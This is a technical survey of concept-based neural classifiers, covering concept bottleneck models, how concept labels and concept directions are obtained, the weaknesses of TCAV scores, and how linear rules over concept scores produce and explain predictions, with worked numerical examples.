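# Decision rules in concept-based neural classifiers and how their predictions are verified

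## How a concept-based classifier works and what there is to verify

A concept-based classifier is a neural network that classifies inputs in two steps. It first scores the input for a list of named properties, such as "wheels" or "curved beak", and then computes the class from those scores. A person who doubts the answer can examine the scores, whereas an ordinary image classifier offers little to examine because its intermediate numbers have no names. In most designs, the rule that turns the scores into a class is also simple enough to write down.

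Researchers call the named properties concepts, and they use the word loosely. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four uses: attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples that a network forms on its own, prototypes (training samples or parts of them), and phrases taken from a textual description of a class. Attributes are the most important of these for decision rules. An attribute is a property with a name people understand, and its concept score, or activation, is the number a model gives for how strongly the property is present in an input. Poeta and colleagues also separate models that contain a layer of concepts by design from methods that look for concepts in a network that is already trained. Only models with a built-in concept layer compute the class from the concepts, while the methods applied after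 training describe a network that works in some other way.

### Two stages and one notation

Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of the field, write the computation as a chain of three functions:

x → z = g(x) → c = h(z) → y = f(c)

Here x is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. The encoder g turns it into an embedding z, a vector of internal activations. The function h turns the embedding into a vector c of K concept scores, and the decision rule f turns those scores into a class y. Usually g and h are large networks that nobody can interpret, while f is small. Many papers combine g and h into a single function and describe two stages, one from input to concepts and one from concepts to class.

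The rule f computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. Only the differences between logits affect the prediction, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves their order unchanged. With two classes, the prediction therefore depends only on the sign of a single difference, which makes it easier to prove things about.

A small example helps to fix the notation. Take three concepts, wheels, metallic and ears, and two classes, truck and cat. For some photograph the model computes

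c = (0.9, 0.6, 0.2),

that is, wheels 0.9, metallic 0.6 and ears 0.2. The rule f turns these three numbers into a truck logit and a cat logit, and if the truck logit is higher the model predicts truck. The names follow the image collection RIVAL10, which has ten classes. In the attribute lists that *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) gives for it, wheels and metallic belong to truck, and ears belong to cat.

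If f receives nothing except c, the classifier is a concept bottleneck model (CBM). The predicted class then depends on x only through c, so two photographs with identical scores get the same class, however different they look. Knab and colleagues point out that the design also assumes that, once the concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the correct class (y ⊥ x | c). This assumption is often false. For example, RIVAL10 also has a class car, and cars have wheels and are metallic too, so the three concepts in the example are not enough to distinguish a car from a truck. A model trained on such a task either loses accuracy or encodes additional information about the class in the scores, which is known as leakage.

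### The original model and its three training schemes

The name and standard form of the design come from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Models that predict attributes first and classes second already existed in 2009, for faces and for animals, but networks trained directly from input to class soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that almost any such network can be turned into a bottleneck model by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a term to the training objective that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. The training data must therefore include labels for the class and for every concept, but at test time the model needs only the input.

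They compared three ways of training the two stages:

- In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and the concept predictor learns separately. The two meet only at test time, when f has to work with predicted scores for the first time.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor comes first, and f then learns from its predictions, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing the class loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ favours accuracy on the class and a large λ favours accuracy on the concepts.

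Joint training lets the network adjust its version of a concept when that helps predict the class. This reduced errors on a task with 200 bird species, where the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential one. A standard network without concept training misclassified 17.5%. All three bottleneck models predicted the concepts well, with average errors between 3.1% and 3.4%. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts such as joint space narrowing, the bottleneck models did about as well as the standard network or slightly better.

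Koh and colleagues valued the design mainly because it allows intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept score with another value and the model recomputes the class. In the toy example, somebody who sees ears in the photograph would raise the third score from 0.2 to 1 and see which class f assigns to (0.9, 0.6, 1). Koh and colleagues simulated this on the x-rays by inserting the radiologists' values. Correcting two concepts lowered the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-level scale.

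The effect of correcting concepts also depended on the training scheme. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model performed best, presumably because its f had learned from true concept labels. A joint model with a very low λ performed slightly worse when given the correct values, because its f had adapted to scores that had drifted away from the concepts.

Networks often compute a concept first as a logit, an unbounded number, which a logistic function then converts to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of about 2.2, for example, becomes 0.9. In the sequential and joint bird models, f took the logits as its input. No logit value naturally means "present", so Koh and colleagues intervened by setting a logit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. When they connected the joint model's f to the scores instead, interventions worked better, but the error without any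 intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

### Where the concept labels come from

The bird photographs come from a dataset, usually called CUB, that most of the later literature also uses. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes its 11,788 images of 200 species. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk answered 28 questions about each image, such as the colour of the belly or the shape of the beak. The possible answers form 312 yes-or-no attributes. The workers also marked the positions of 15 body parts, which show where in an image the evidence for a concept should lie. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some images also appear in ImageNet, which is used to pretrain many encoders, so these encoders may already have been trained on part of the test set.

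Few studies use the 312 attributes as they stand. The workers were not bird experts, and one might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still follows the same steps. Researchers have since criticized this procedure because it gives all images of a species the same concept labels, including labels for parts that a given photograph does not show.

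CUB is unusual in having concept labels at all. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, give the scarcity of such datasets as the reason why bottleneck models are hard to train and to evaluate, and they generate synthetic data instead. The more common way out is to let other AI models supply the concepts. In Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, no person labels any image for concepts. The procedure runs as follows:

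1. The language model GPT-3 receives prompts for each class, such as a request to list the most important features for recognizing it. The answers form a long draft list of concepts.
2. Filters remove entries that are longer than 30 characters, nearly synonymous with a class or with another concept, or apparently absent from the training images.
3. CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common embedding space, computes how well each training image matches each concept's text. These similarity values take the place of labels.
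4. A layer of concept units learns to rise and fall with the similarity values across the training images. Units that follow them poorly are dropped, along with their concepts.
5. A linear rule learns the classes from the remaining units, under a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

On ImageNet, this produced a model with 4,505 concepts and 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the standard network. Oikarinen and colleagues say it was the first bottleneck model at that scale.

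CLIP similarity is one of several substitutes for a human label. Some methods ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, a yes-or-no question about each concept. Others run an object detector that draws a box around whatever matches the concept's description. A third group uses an unsupervised method to find recurring patterns in the embeddings, and then a model or a person names them.

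Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such labels with the existing annotations on three datasets and found that their quality varied widely. On CUB, the detector Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On simple computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, its precision fell to 0.18, and CLIP, the most precise model there, reached only 0.32. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic pictures were too unlike the models' training data. They tested models of the modest size that such classifiers normally use, and larger ones might do better. Their results also show that good class predictions are weak evidence for good concepts. On the synthetic scenes, a label-free model predicted the class almost as well as a model trained on the true concept labels, although its concept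 scores matched those labels far less well.

A compromise is to collect a few expert labels and extend them to other images. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) fit a statistical model that does this for images near the labelled ones in the embedding space. With labels on as little as 1% of the data, it predicted concepts more accurately than models that relied on the vision-language model alone.

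### Which rules are in use

Researchers have put more effort into concepts than into varying the rule f. Knab and colleagues catalogued 108 papers on bottleneck models, more than 80% of which cover only images. The totals from their entries for the final stage are as follows.

| Type of rule | Papers | How it reaches the class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 71 | adds up weighted concept scores (one of these papers also uses a small neural network) |
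| Small neural network | 16 | passes the scores through further layers, which are hard to read |
| Symbolic | 6 | applies logical rules or other explicit reasoning |
| Graph network | 3 | combines concepts along the links of a graph |
| Language model | 3 | infers the class from the list of concepts |
| Other | 9 | various |

Two thirds of the papers thus rely on weighted sums. However, the count leaves out some concept-based rules. Knab and colleagues treat networks that compare an input with stored prototypes as a neighbouring field because these networks do not predict named concepts, whereas Poeta and colleagues count prototypes as concepts.

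### What "verified" can mean

Suppose a developer says that the toy classifier predicts truck whenever the wheels score is above 0.8 and the ears score is below 0.3. The photograph with scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) fits this rule. One might want to check three separate things before relying on it.

Showing that the stated rule holds for all inputs in some range requires a proof, because the developer's statement covers infinitely many combinations of scores, including every possible value of metallic. Testing a thousand photographs may turn up a counterexample, but it cannot show that none exists. The difficulty of the proof depends on whether the range is over concept scores, embeddings or pixel values. A range of concept scores involves only f, a range of embeddings also involves h, and a range of pixel values involves the entire network.

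*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a classifier's decision can depend on information other than the concepts it displays. Some architectures display one score per concept but pass a longer internal vector to the decision rule, so the displayed scores do not determine the class. The displayed scores can also carry unrelated information themselves. For example, if the score for "metallic" were 0.60 for every truck and 0.61 for every cat on a steel table, a rule could separate the two classes using a difference that says nothing meaningful about metal.

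One thing to verify is whether the scores track the concepts they name. A wheels score of 0.9 should come from wheels, but it could also come from asphalt if most wheels in the training images stood on a road. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues worry that a model may predict "curved beak" from cues to the species as a whole. The score would usually be right, but it would stay the same if somebody painted over the beak. In the literature, grounding means that a score responds to the visible evidence for its concept.

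A favourable answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. A proof that a high wheels score and a low ears score always give "truck" remains valid if the wheels score actually detects asphalt, but the proof is then about asphalt. The same mismatch affects interventions. Saralajew and colleagues note that when a person looks at the beak and corrects "curved beak", the value they supply means something different to them from what it meant during training.

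Papers most often report class accuracy and concept accuracy, which settle none of this. Koh and colleagues cautioned that a model can reach high concept accuracy through accidental correlations if the validation images share them. Six years later, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, found that researchers still judge bottleneck models mostly by these two numbers, and that both can be high even when a model has leakage and weak grounding. For models trained on concept labels, they propose measuring five more properties, including leakage and whether the evidence behind a score lies in the right part of the image. All of these measurements use a finite set of images, so they cannot establish that a rule holds for every input in a range.

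## How concepts are represented as directions in activation space

The original bottleneck models had a layer with one unit per concept, trained to predict human labels. Much of the later work starts from a network that was not trained on concepts and looks for each concept in its embeddings. This work usually assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, a vector v in embedding space, and that moving an embedding z along v adds more of the concept. The score for "metallic" then measures how far z extends along the metallic direction, or how closely it points that way.

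Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) say its main support is that a single linear layer on top of a network's embeddings can often solve tasks about what an image shows. The hypothesis may not hold for every concept. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) warn that a network may entangle its concepts, in which case no such directions exist.

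### From a direction to a score

Two formulas turn an embedding and a direction into a number. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

z · v = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₚvₚ

The cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(z, v) = (z · v) / (‖z‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, whereas the dot product also scales with the length of z.

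A threshold on either number gives a yes-or-no rule for the concept. *Which Direction to Choose?* (Kaltampanidis, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2025) describes the geometry of both rules. The hyperplane rule accepts z if w · z − b ≥ 0, where w is the direction and b the threshold. Its boundary is flat (a straight line in two dimensions) and perpendicular to w. The cosine rule accepts z if the angle between z and an axis is at most θ, so the accepted embeddings fill a cone with its tip at the origin.

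The hyperplane and cosine rules can classify the same embedding differently. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (2, 2) have dot products of 1 and 2 with the direction (1, 0), and cosines of 1 and 0.71. A hyperplane rule with threshold 1.5 accepts only (2, 2). A cosine rule with threshold 0.9, which accepts embeddings within about 26 degrees of the direction, accepts only (1, 0). Doubling the length of (1, 0) raises its dot product to 2, so the hyperplane rule accepts it too, but its cosine stays at 1.

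Kaltampanidis and colleagues compared the rules on two vision transformers trained on unlabeled images. The tasks were to recognize 200 image classes and to find objects, parts, materials and textures in image regions. The hyperplane rule separated the categories better in most experiments, which suggests that the length of these embeddings, or their position relative to the origin, carries useful information. The result may not hold for CLIP, because its training explicitly raises the cosine between the embeddings of an image and its caption.

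### Three sources of directions

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe the best-known method, which needs example images, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collect pictures that show a concept, such as striped textures, and a second set of random pictures. They pass both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to separate their embeddings at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's side. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. A second concept can also replace the random pictures. For example, a classifier trained on brown hair against black hair gives a relative CAV, which measures whether an embedding lies closer to one or the other.

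A concept activation vector (CAV) reflects whatever distinguishes the example pictures from the rest, even if the difference was unintended. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The three top-ranked photographs showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the examples. When they used a CAV for female models to sort photographs of neckties, the top-ranked photographs all showed women.

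With a vision-language model such as CLIP, a concept's direction can be obtained from text alone. For example, the embedding of a text about metal can serve as the direction for metal among the image embeddings. Mangal and colleagues write several captions for each concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object" and "a photo containing a metallic object", and average their text embeddings, which reduces the influence of any one wording. An image's score for the concept is the cosine between its embedding and this average.

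However, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in two separate cones, a known defect of the shared space. They correct for this by mean-centring, or subtracting each set's average embedding before computing cosines. This can change the cosines a lot. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

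Both of these methods start from a list of concepts. Dictionary methods instead search the embeddings for directions first and name them afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, apply to CLIP as follows:

1. An encoder maps each embedding to a much longer list of activations, and a sparsity constraint leaves only a few of them non-zero.
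2. A decoder rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of stored vectors, with the activations as the weights.
3. Training adjusts both parts until the rebuilt embedding is close to the original. The stored vectors then form a dictionary of directions.
4. Each stored vector receives a name, the entry in a large vocabulary whose text embedding has the highest cosine with it.

Wittenmayer and colleagues train their dictionary on the embeddings of image patches, so they can show where in a picture each entry is active. They also require the first entries to rebuild the embedding without the later ones, so the early entries tend to represent general concepts and the later ones details. The simple naming step worked well for the general concepts but failed for the detailed ones, so they had to add information about which concepts occur together.

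*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with naming directions. If the vocabulary contains "red" and "apple" but not "red apple", the best match for a red-apple direction is one of the two words, and half of the meaning is lost. The paper therefore describes a direction as a weighted sum of several concept embeddings. One direction in CLIP was described as 0.31 "pink red" plus 0.16 "red telephone" plus smaller amounts of other reds. The directions come from the network's weights, so finding them requires no images.

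### Reading one model with another model's directions

A text-derived direction belongs to CLIP's embedding space and cannot be applied directly to another network, whose embeddings may have a different number of entries and a different meaning for each. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a very simple translation between the two spaces often suffices. It is an affine map, a matrix M plus a constant vector d. If f(x) is the embedding of image x in the other network and g(x) is its embedding in CLIP, they choose M and d to minimize the average over many images of

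‖M f(x) + d − g(x)‖²

Fitting the map is ordinary least-squares regression. It needs images but no labels, and the same map works for any number of concepts. To score an image for "metallic", one computes its embedding in the network under study, applies the map, and takes the cosine between the result and CLIP's vector for "metallic". Moayeri and colleagues used only affine maps because a more flexible function might change the meaning of the embedding.

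They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in CLIP's embeddings that the mapped embeddings predict on test images. They also measured retained accuracy, which is the accuracy of the target model's own classifier on mapped embeddings divided by its accuracy on the target model's own embeddings. Networks with quite different designs and training mapped well onto CLIP. Mapping from CLIP to the other networks worked less well, probably because CLIP's embeddings have fewer entries than those of most other models, so a regression has less to predict from.

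A good fit does not guarantee good concept scores. On RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues compared mapped scores with human attribute labels and obtained an area under the ROC curve of 0.8, meaning that a random image with an attribute scored higher than a random image without it about 80% of the time. A linear rule on the same scores still predicted the class correctly 93.8% of the time.

Mangal and colleagues fitted such a map from a ResNet18 to CLIP, with an R² of about 0.79. In one example, the ResNet mistook a photograph of a plane for a ship. CLIP's classifier recognized the plane from CLIP's own embedding but predicted "ship" from the ResNet's mapped embedding. They present this as evidence that the two spaces do not match exactly. For someone analysing the ResNet, though, the result is partly welcome because the mapped embedding preserved the ResNet's mistake.

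The map also converts each CLIP direction into a direction for the other network. If q is CLIP's vector for a concept and z an embedding in the other network, then

q · (Mz + d) = (Mᵀq) · z + q · d

We can therefore use the vector Mᵀq to read the concept from z, up to a constant. But adding Mᵀq to z would not necessarily have the same effect as adding the concept to the picture.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

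The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the embedding. Suppose that embeddings have two entries. Metal in the picture adds (1, 0) per unit, and brightness adds (1, 1) per unit. Brightness is noise as far as metal is concerned, and it is correlated noise because it changes both entries together. Four photographs then look like this:

| Photograph | Metal | Brightness | Embedding z | (1, 0) · z | (1, −1) · z |
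|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome bumper in shade | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Chrome bumper in sun | 1 | 3 | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| Wool blanket in shade | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Wool blanket in sun | 0 | 3 | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |

Metal moves the embedding along (1, 0), but a detector that uses (1, 0) scores the sunlit blanket higher than the shaded bumper. The direction (1, −1) works perfectly because it is perpendicular to (1, 1), the effect of brightness, so brightness does not change the score. However, (1, −1) describes the effect of metal poorly. Since (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), a step along it adds two units of metal and removes one unit of brightness.

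Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, showed that CAVs have this problem. A linear classifier learns to separate two sets of examples, so its weights tilt away from anything that makes the sets harder to separate. They propose using the difference between the mean embeddings of examples with and without the concept. In the table, these means are (3, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference is (1, 0), which is the correct direction.

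To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues used concepts whose true direction they could measure: timestamps inserted into photographs of skin lesions, increased brightness in hand x-rays, and exchangeable parts of computer-generated birds. They measured the true direction by comparing the embeddings of the same picture with and without the concept. In a VGG16 network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, at all 13 layers tested and on all three datasets. The classifier's weights separated the examples better. The researchers therefore recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present, as in a bottleneck model, and the difference of means for studying how a network responds to the concept.

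The difference of means also has a weakness. It recovers the concept's own direction only if the pictures' other properties are balanced between the two sets. If the table contained only the bumper in the sun and the blanket in the shade, the difference would be (4, 3) − (1, 1) = (3, 2), which is one unit of metal and two of brightness.

Doumanoglou and colleagues build on this distinction and assign two vectors to each concept. The decoding direction w reads the concept from an embedding, and the encoding direction s is the one along which the concept is written into it. In their simplest model, an embedding is

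z = αs + βd

where α is the amount of the concept, d is the effect of everything else and β is the amount of that. A decoding direction with w · d = 0 and w · s = 1 returns exactly α. In the example, s = (1, 0), d = (1, 1) and w = (1, −1). Once w is known, the formula

s = cov(z, w · z) / var(w · z)

gives the encoding direction. It measures how each entry of the embedding changes, on average, as the amount of the concept rises, and it assumes that β does not depend on α.

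Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both sets of directions from unlabelled images. Their method groups patch embeddings by direction to obtain the detectors and estimates an encoding direction for each. Another training term links embeddings with uncertain detector outputs to uncertain class predictions, which favours concepts that influence the network's output. The method recovered the true pairs of directions on synthetic data. Because the true pairs are not available for real networks, they measure how well the detectors match annotated image regions instead.

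The two vectors together let us calculate how much a concept contributed to one prediction. Suppose the truck logit is a · z = z₁ + 2z₂, with a = (1, 2). One unit of metal adds a · s = 1 to this logit, and one unit of brightness adds a · d = 3. The photograph of the chrome bumper in the sun has a truck logit of 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, of which metal accounts for 1 and brightness for 9. The decoding direction gives the amount of metal in the photograph, and the encoding direction gives the effect of each unit on the logit.

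### How strongly a class responds to a concept

If a direction detects stripes well, the network's embeddings contain information about stripes, but the network may not use that information to recognize zebras. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a network encodes a concept from whether its prediction depends on that concept. Kim and colleagues designed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to answer the second question.

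TCAV starts from the sensitivity of a class logit to the concept. Let ℓₖ(z) be the logit of class k for embedding z, and v the concept direction. The sensitivity is the directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes as z begins to move along v:

S(z) = ∇ℓₖ(z) · v

The gradient ∇ℓₖ(z) lists how the logit responds to a small change in each entry of z. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which S is positive, regardless of how large S is. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for 90% of the zebra images.

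The score becomes nearly useless when the part of the network after z is linear, as it is in many image classifiers if one takes z from the layer before the output. The logit is then ℓₖ(z) = aₖ · z + bₖ, and a step of size ε along v changes it by

aₖ · (z + εv) + bₖ − (aₖ · z + bₖ) = ε (aₖ · v)

The embedding z cancels, so every image has the same sensitivity, aₖ · v. The TCAV score is therefore 1 if aₖ · v is positive and 0 otherwise. Reversing a direction reverses the sign of its sensitivity, so about half of all randomly drawn directions also get a score of 1.

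With a linear head, an inaccurate direction can also reverse the result. For the truck logit with a = (1, 2), the encoding direction of metal gives a · (1, 0) = 1 and a TCAV score of 1. The detector gives a · (1, −1) = −1 and a score of 0. Adding metal raises the logit, so the detector's score is wrong. Pahde and colleagues constructed a similar case with a model that ignores the concept, and found that the sensitivity measured with classifier weights depended on the angle of the noise. On the synthetic birds, each class is recognizable by only one part, so the score should be the most extreme possible. The difference of means gave that score on all three networks they tested, while classifier weights gave it on only one.

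A TCAV score can also mislead because the predicted class depends only on differences between logits. If a step along v raises the truck logit by 1 and the cat logit by 3, the TCAV score for truck is 1, yet the step makes the model less likely to predict "truck". For a linear head, (a_truck − a_cat) · v gives the change in the truck logit relative to the cat logit.

The TCAV score can fail even when the head is only approximately linear. In *CoLMbo-SV*, Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2026) studied a system that judges whether two voice recordings come from the same speaker. The system includes a small neural network that turns two voice embeddings into a verification score. The network's gradients pointed in nearly the same direction for all pairs of recordings, with an average cosine of 0.94 to their mean, so the choice of concept direction almost fixed the sign of the sensitivity. Of the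 random directions they tried, 25% had a TCAV score below 0.05 and another 30% had one above 0.95. More than half of these meaningless directions therefore had scores that looked like strong evidence for or against a concept, and they report that a test based on such scores "passes nearly everything".

The replacement score takes into account the size of the sensitivity. It is the average of |∇ℓ(z) · v|, where v is the direction being tested, divided by the average length of the gradient ∇ℓ(z). Random directions had a mean score of 0.043 with little variation, so real concepts could score distinguishably higher.

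### Tests a direction should pass

Kim and colleagues caution that a linear classifier returns a direction for any two sets of pictures, even two random ones. The first check is therefore how well the direction separates examples that were not used to fit it. Baali and colleagues required a balanced accuracy of at least 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50, on speakers who were not in the training data. They also shuffled the labels 200 times to see how often chance would do as well. Fourteen of their twenty acoustic properties passed. The direction for the delay before voicing starts after a consonant reached only 0.56 to 0.57, so it had almost no relation to that delay.

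Held-out examples should also differ from the training examples in any other feature that might reveal the answer. In the two-photograph version of the metal example, a brightness detector would have scored perfectly, and it would still do so on any test set where all the metal is in the sun.

A second test compares the concept direction with random ones. Kim and colleagues trained each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and kept the concept only if its TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5. This removes directions that change sign from one run to the next, but even a tiny sensitivity passes if its sign is stable. Comparing the size of the effect with that of random directions is stricter. For the verification network of Baali and colleagues, only the range and standard deviation of pitch had a larger effect than random directions after correction for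 multiple tests. Average pitch did not, although the voice embeddings encoded it better than any other property, with an accuracy of 0.905.

The direction and any score derived from it should also stay the same when somebody repeats the analysis with other examples. Schnoor and colleagues note that the variance of CAVs falls in proportion to 1/N for N examples, but the variance of TCAV scores does not always keep falling. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) measured TCAV scores for striped, zigzagged and dotted textures on ImageNet while adding more random pictures. The variance fell at first and then often levelled off. They attribute this to images with a sensitivity close to zero, for which even a minute change in the CAV can flip the sign. With a linear head, all images share one sensitivity, so if it is close to zero, the whole score can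 jump from 0 to 1.

Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. They divide each sensitivity by its standard deviation τ, an estimate of how much it would vary if one fitted the CAV again on new examples, and apply the cumulative normal distribution Φ:

vote = Φ(S / τ)

A sensitivity of zero contributes 0.5, and one of 0.4 standard deviations contributes 0.66, where TCAV would count 1. If the errors in S are normally distributed and all values were equally likely beforehand, each contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. For a linear head, this gives a graded result between 0 and 1, but the result is still the same for every image and concerns only the sign of the sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues also advise against the common practice of splitting the examples into batches and averaging the scores of many CAVs. Under their assumptions,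 one CAV fitted on all the examples can match the expected average with about a third less variance.

Text-derived directions are not computed from a sample of pictures, so the corresponding stability check is to vary the captions. Stability is a more serious problem for learned dictionaries. Gentile and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on similar data can produce entirely different dictionaries, so a concept found in one run may have no counterpart in the next.

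## Rules that add up weighted concept scores

The most common decision rule multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results. For K concepts, the logit of class k is

ℓₖ(c) = bₖ + wₖ₁c₁ + wₖ₂c₂ + … + wₖKcK

or bₖ + wₖ · c for short. The bias bₖ is a constant, and wₖⱼ is the weight of concept j for class k. If the weight is positive, more of the concept raises the logit, and if it is negative, more of the concept lowers it.

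In the toy example, let truck have the weights (2, 1, −2), cat the weights (−2, −1, 3), and both classes a bias of 0. The photograph with scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) then gives these results:

| Concept | Score | Contribution to truck | Contribution to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.9 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −2 × 0.9 = −1.8 |
| Metallic | 0.6 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | −1 × 0.6 = −0.6 |
| Ears | 0.2 | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
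| Logit | | 2.0 | −1.8 |

The model predicts truck. Each concept's contribution to the logit is its weight times its score. The contributions and the bias add up to the logit, so listing them describes this last step exactly. The list does not explain why the wheels score was 0.9.

### Absent concepts as evidence

The table has ears lowering the truck logit by 0.4, although the photograph shows hardly any ears. Most people would count the lack of ears in favour of truck. The table counts it against truck because it compares each score with 0. We can compare each score with its average c̄ⱼ over the training images instead:

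ℓₖ(c) = (bₖ + wₖ · c̄) + Σⱼ wₖⱼ(cⱼ − c̄ⱼ)

The first bracket is the logit of an average image, and the sum shows how each concept moves this image's logit away from it. If the average scores are (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), the average image has a truck logit of 0.4. Wheels add 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and metallic adds 0.2. Ears now count in favour of truck, adding −2 × (−0.3) = 0.6. The total is again 2.0.

The result depends on the training images. If ears were rare in them, with an average score of 0.1, the same photograph would have an above-average ear score and the contribution of ears would be −0.2. The logit is 2.0 in every case, so a list of contributions is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the scores were compared with.

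Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every concept score in their label-free model to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before they learn the weights. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the concept "a red head" contributed most to the logit, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also raised it.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) applies the same decomposition to a model that accounts for which concepts occur together. The model first estimates how likely an image is to belong to each of several latent classes, which are typical combinations of concepts that it learns without latent-class labels. Each latent class has its own probability for every concept, and the concept score is the weighted average of these probabilities. On CUB, one latent class grouped uniformly black birds from three families, including blackbirds and a crow. The model classified 72.4%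 of the test images correctly, compared with 67.3% for a similar model that predicts each concept separately. Park's model also updates related concepts after an intervention.

The last step is a weighted sum of concepts that are either present or absent. When Park broke down the prediction for a rose-breasted grosbeak, five of the eight largest contributions came from absent concepts. The two largest came from the lack of a solid pattern on the belly and on the breast. "Absent" here means less likely than in an average training image, so "black bill", with a probability of 0.20, counted as absent.

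The decomposition is exact for the expected logit, which is the logit averaged over the model's distribution of concept combinations. It is not exact for the class probability that the model reports, because the model averages the class probabilities computed for each sampled combination, and this average is not a sum of concept contributions.

### Choosing between two classes

For a linear rule, the margin between truck and cat, meaning the difference between their logits, is

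ℓ_truck − ℓ_cat = (b_truck − b_cat) + (w_truck − w_cat) · c

The difference between the weight vectors is (4, 2, −5), so the photograph has a margin of 3.6 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 3.8. If the other two scores stayed the same, the ears score would have to exceed 0.96 for the model to predict cat.

Contributions to a single logit can mislead because many sets of weights produce the same predictions. If we add 3 to the ears weight of both classes, truck has the weights (2, 1, 1) and cat has (−2, −1, 6). Every photograph still gets the same class, with the same margin. But the contribution of ears to the truck logit changes from −0.4 to +0.2, while their contribution to the margin stays at −1.0.

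Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, use the margin to explain networks that have no concept layer. They call the predicted class the target and the alternative the foil. The method works as follows:

1. It collects embeddings of images of the target class and finds ten directions such that each embedding is approximately a sum of non-negative amounts of them. These directions serve as concepts.
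2. It writes the embedding of a new image as amounts u₁, …, u₁₀ of these concepts.
3. It computes how the margin between target and foil changes as all the amounts grow from zero to their values in the image, and assigns each concept its share of the change.

If the rest of the network is linear, the third step has a simple result. The share of concept i is

uᵢ × (a_target − a_foil) · vᵢ

where vᵢ is the concept's direction and the vectors a are the output weights of the two classes. This is the amount of the concept times a difference between weights, as in the toy example.

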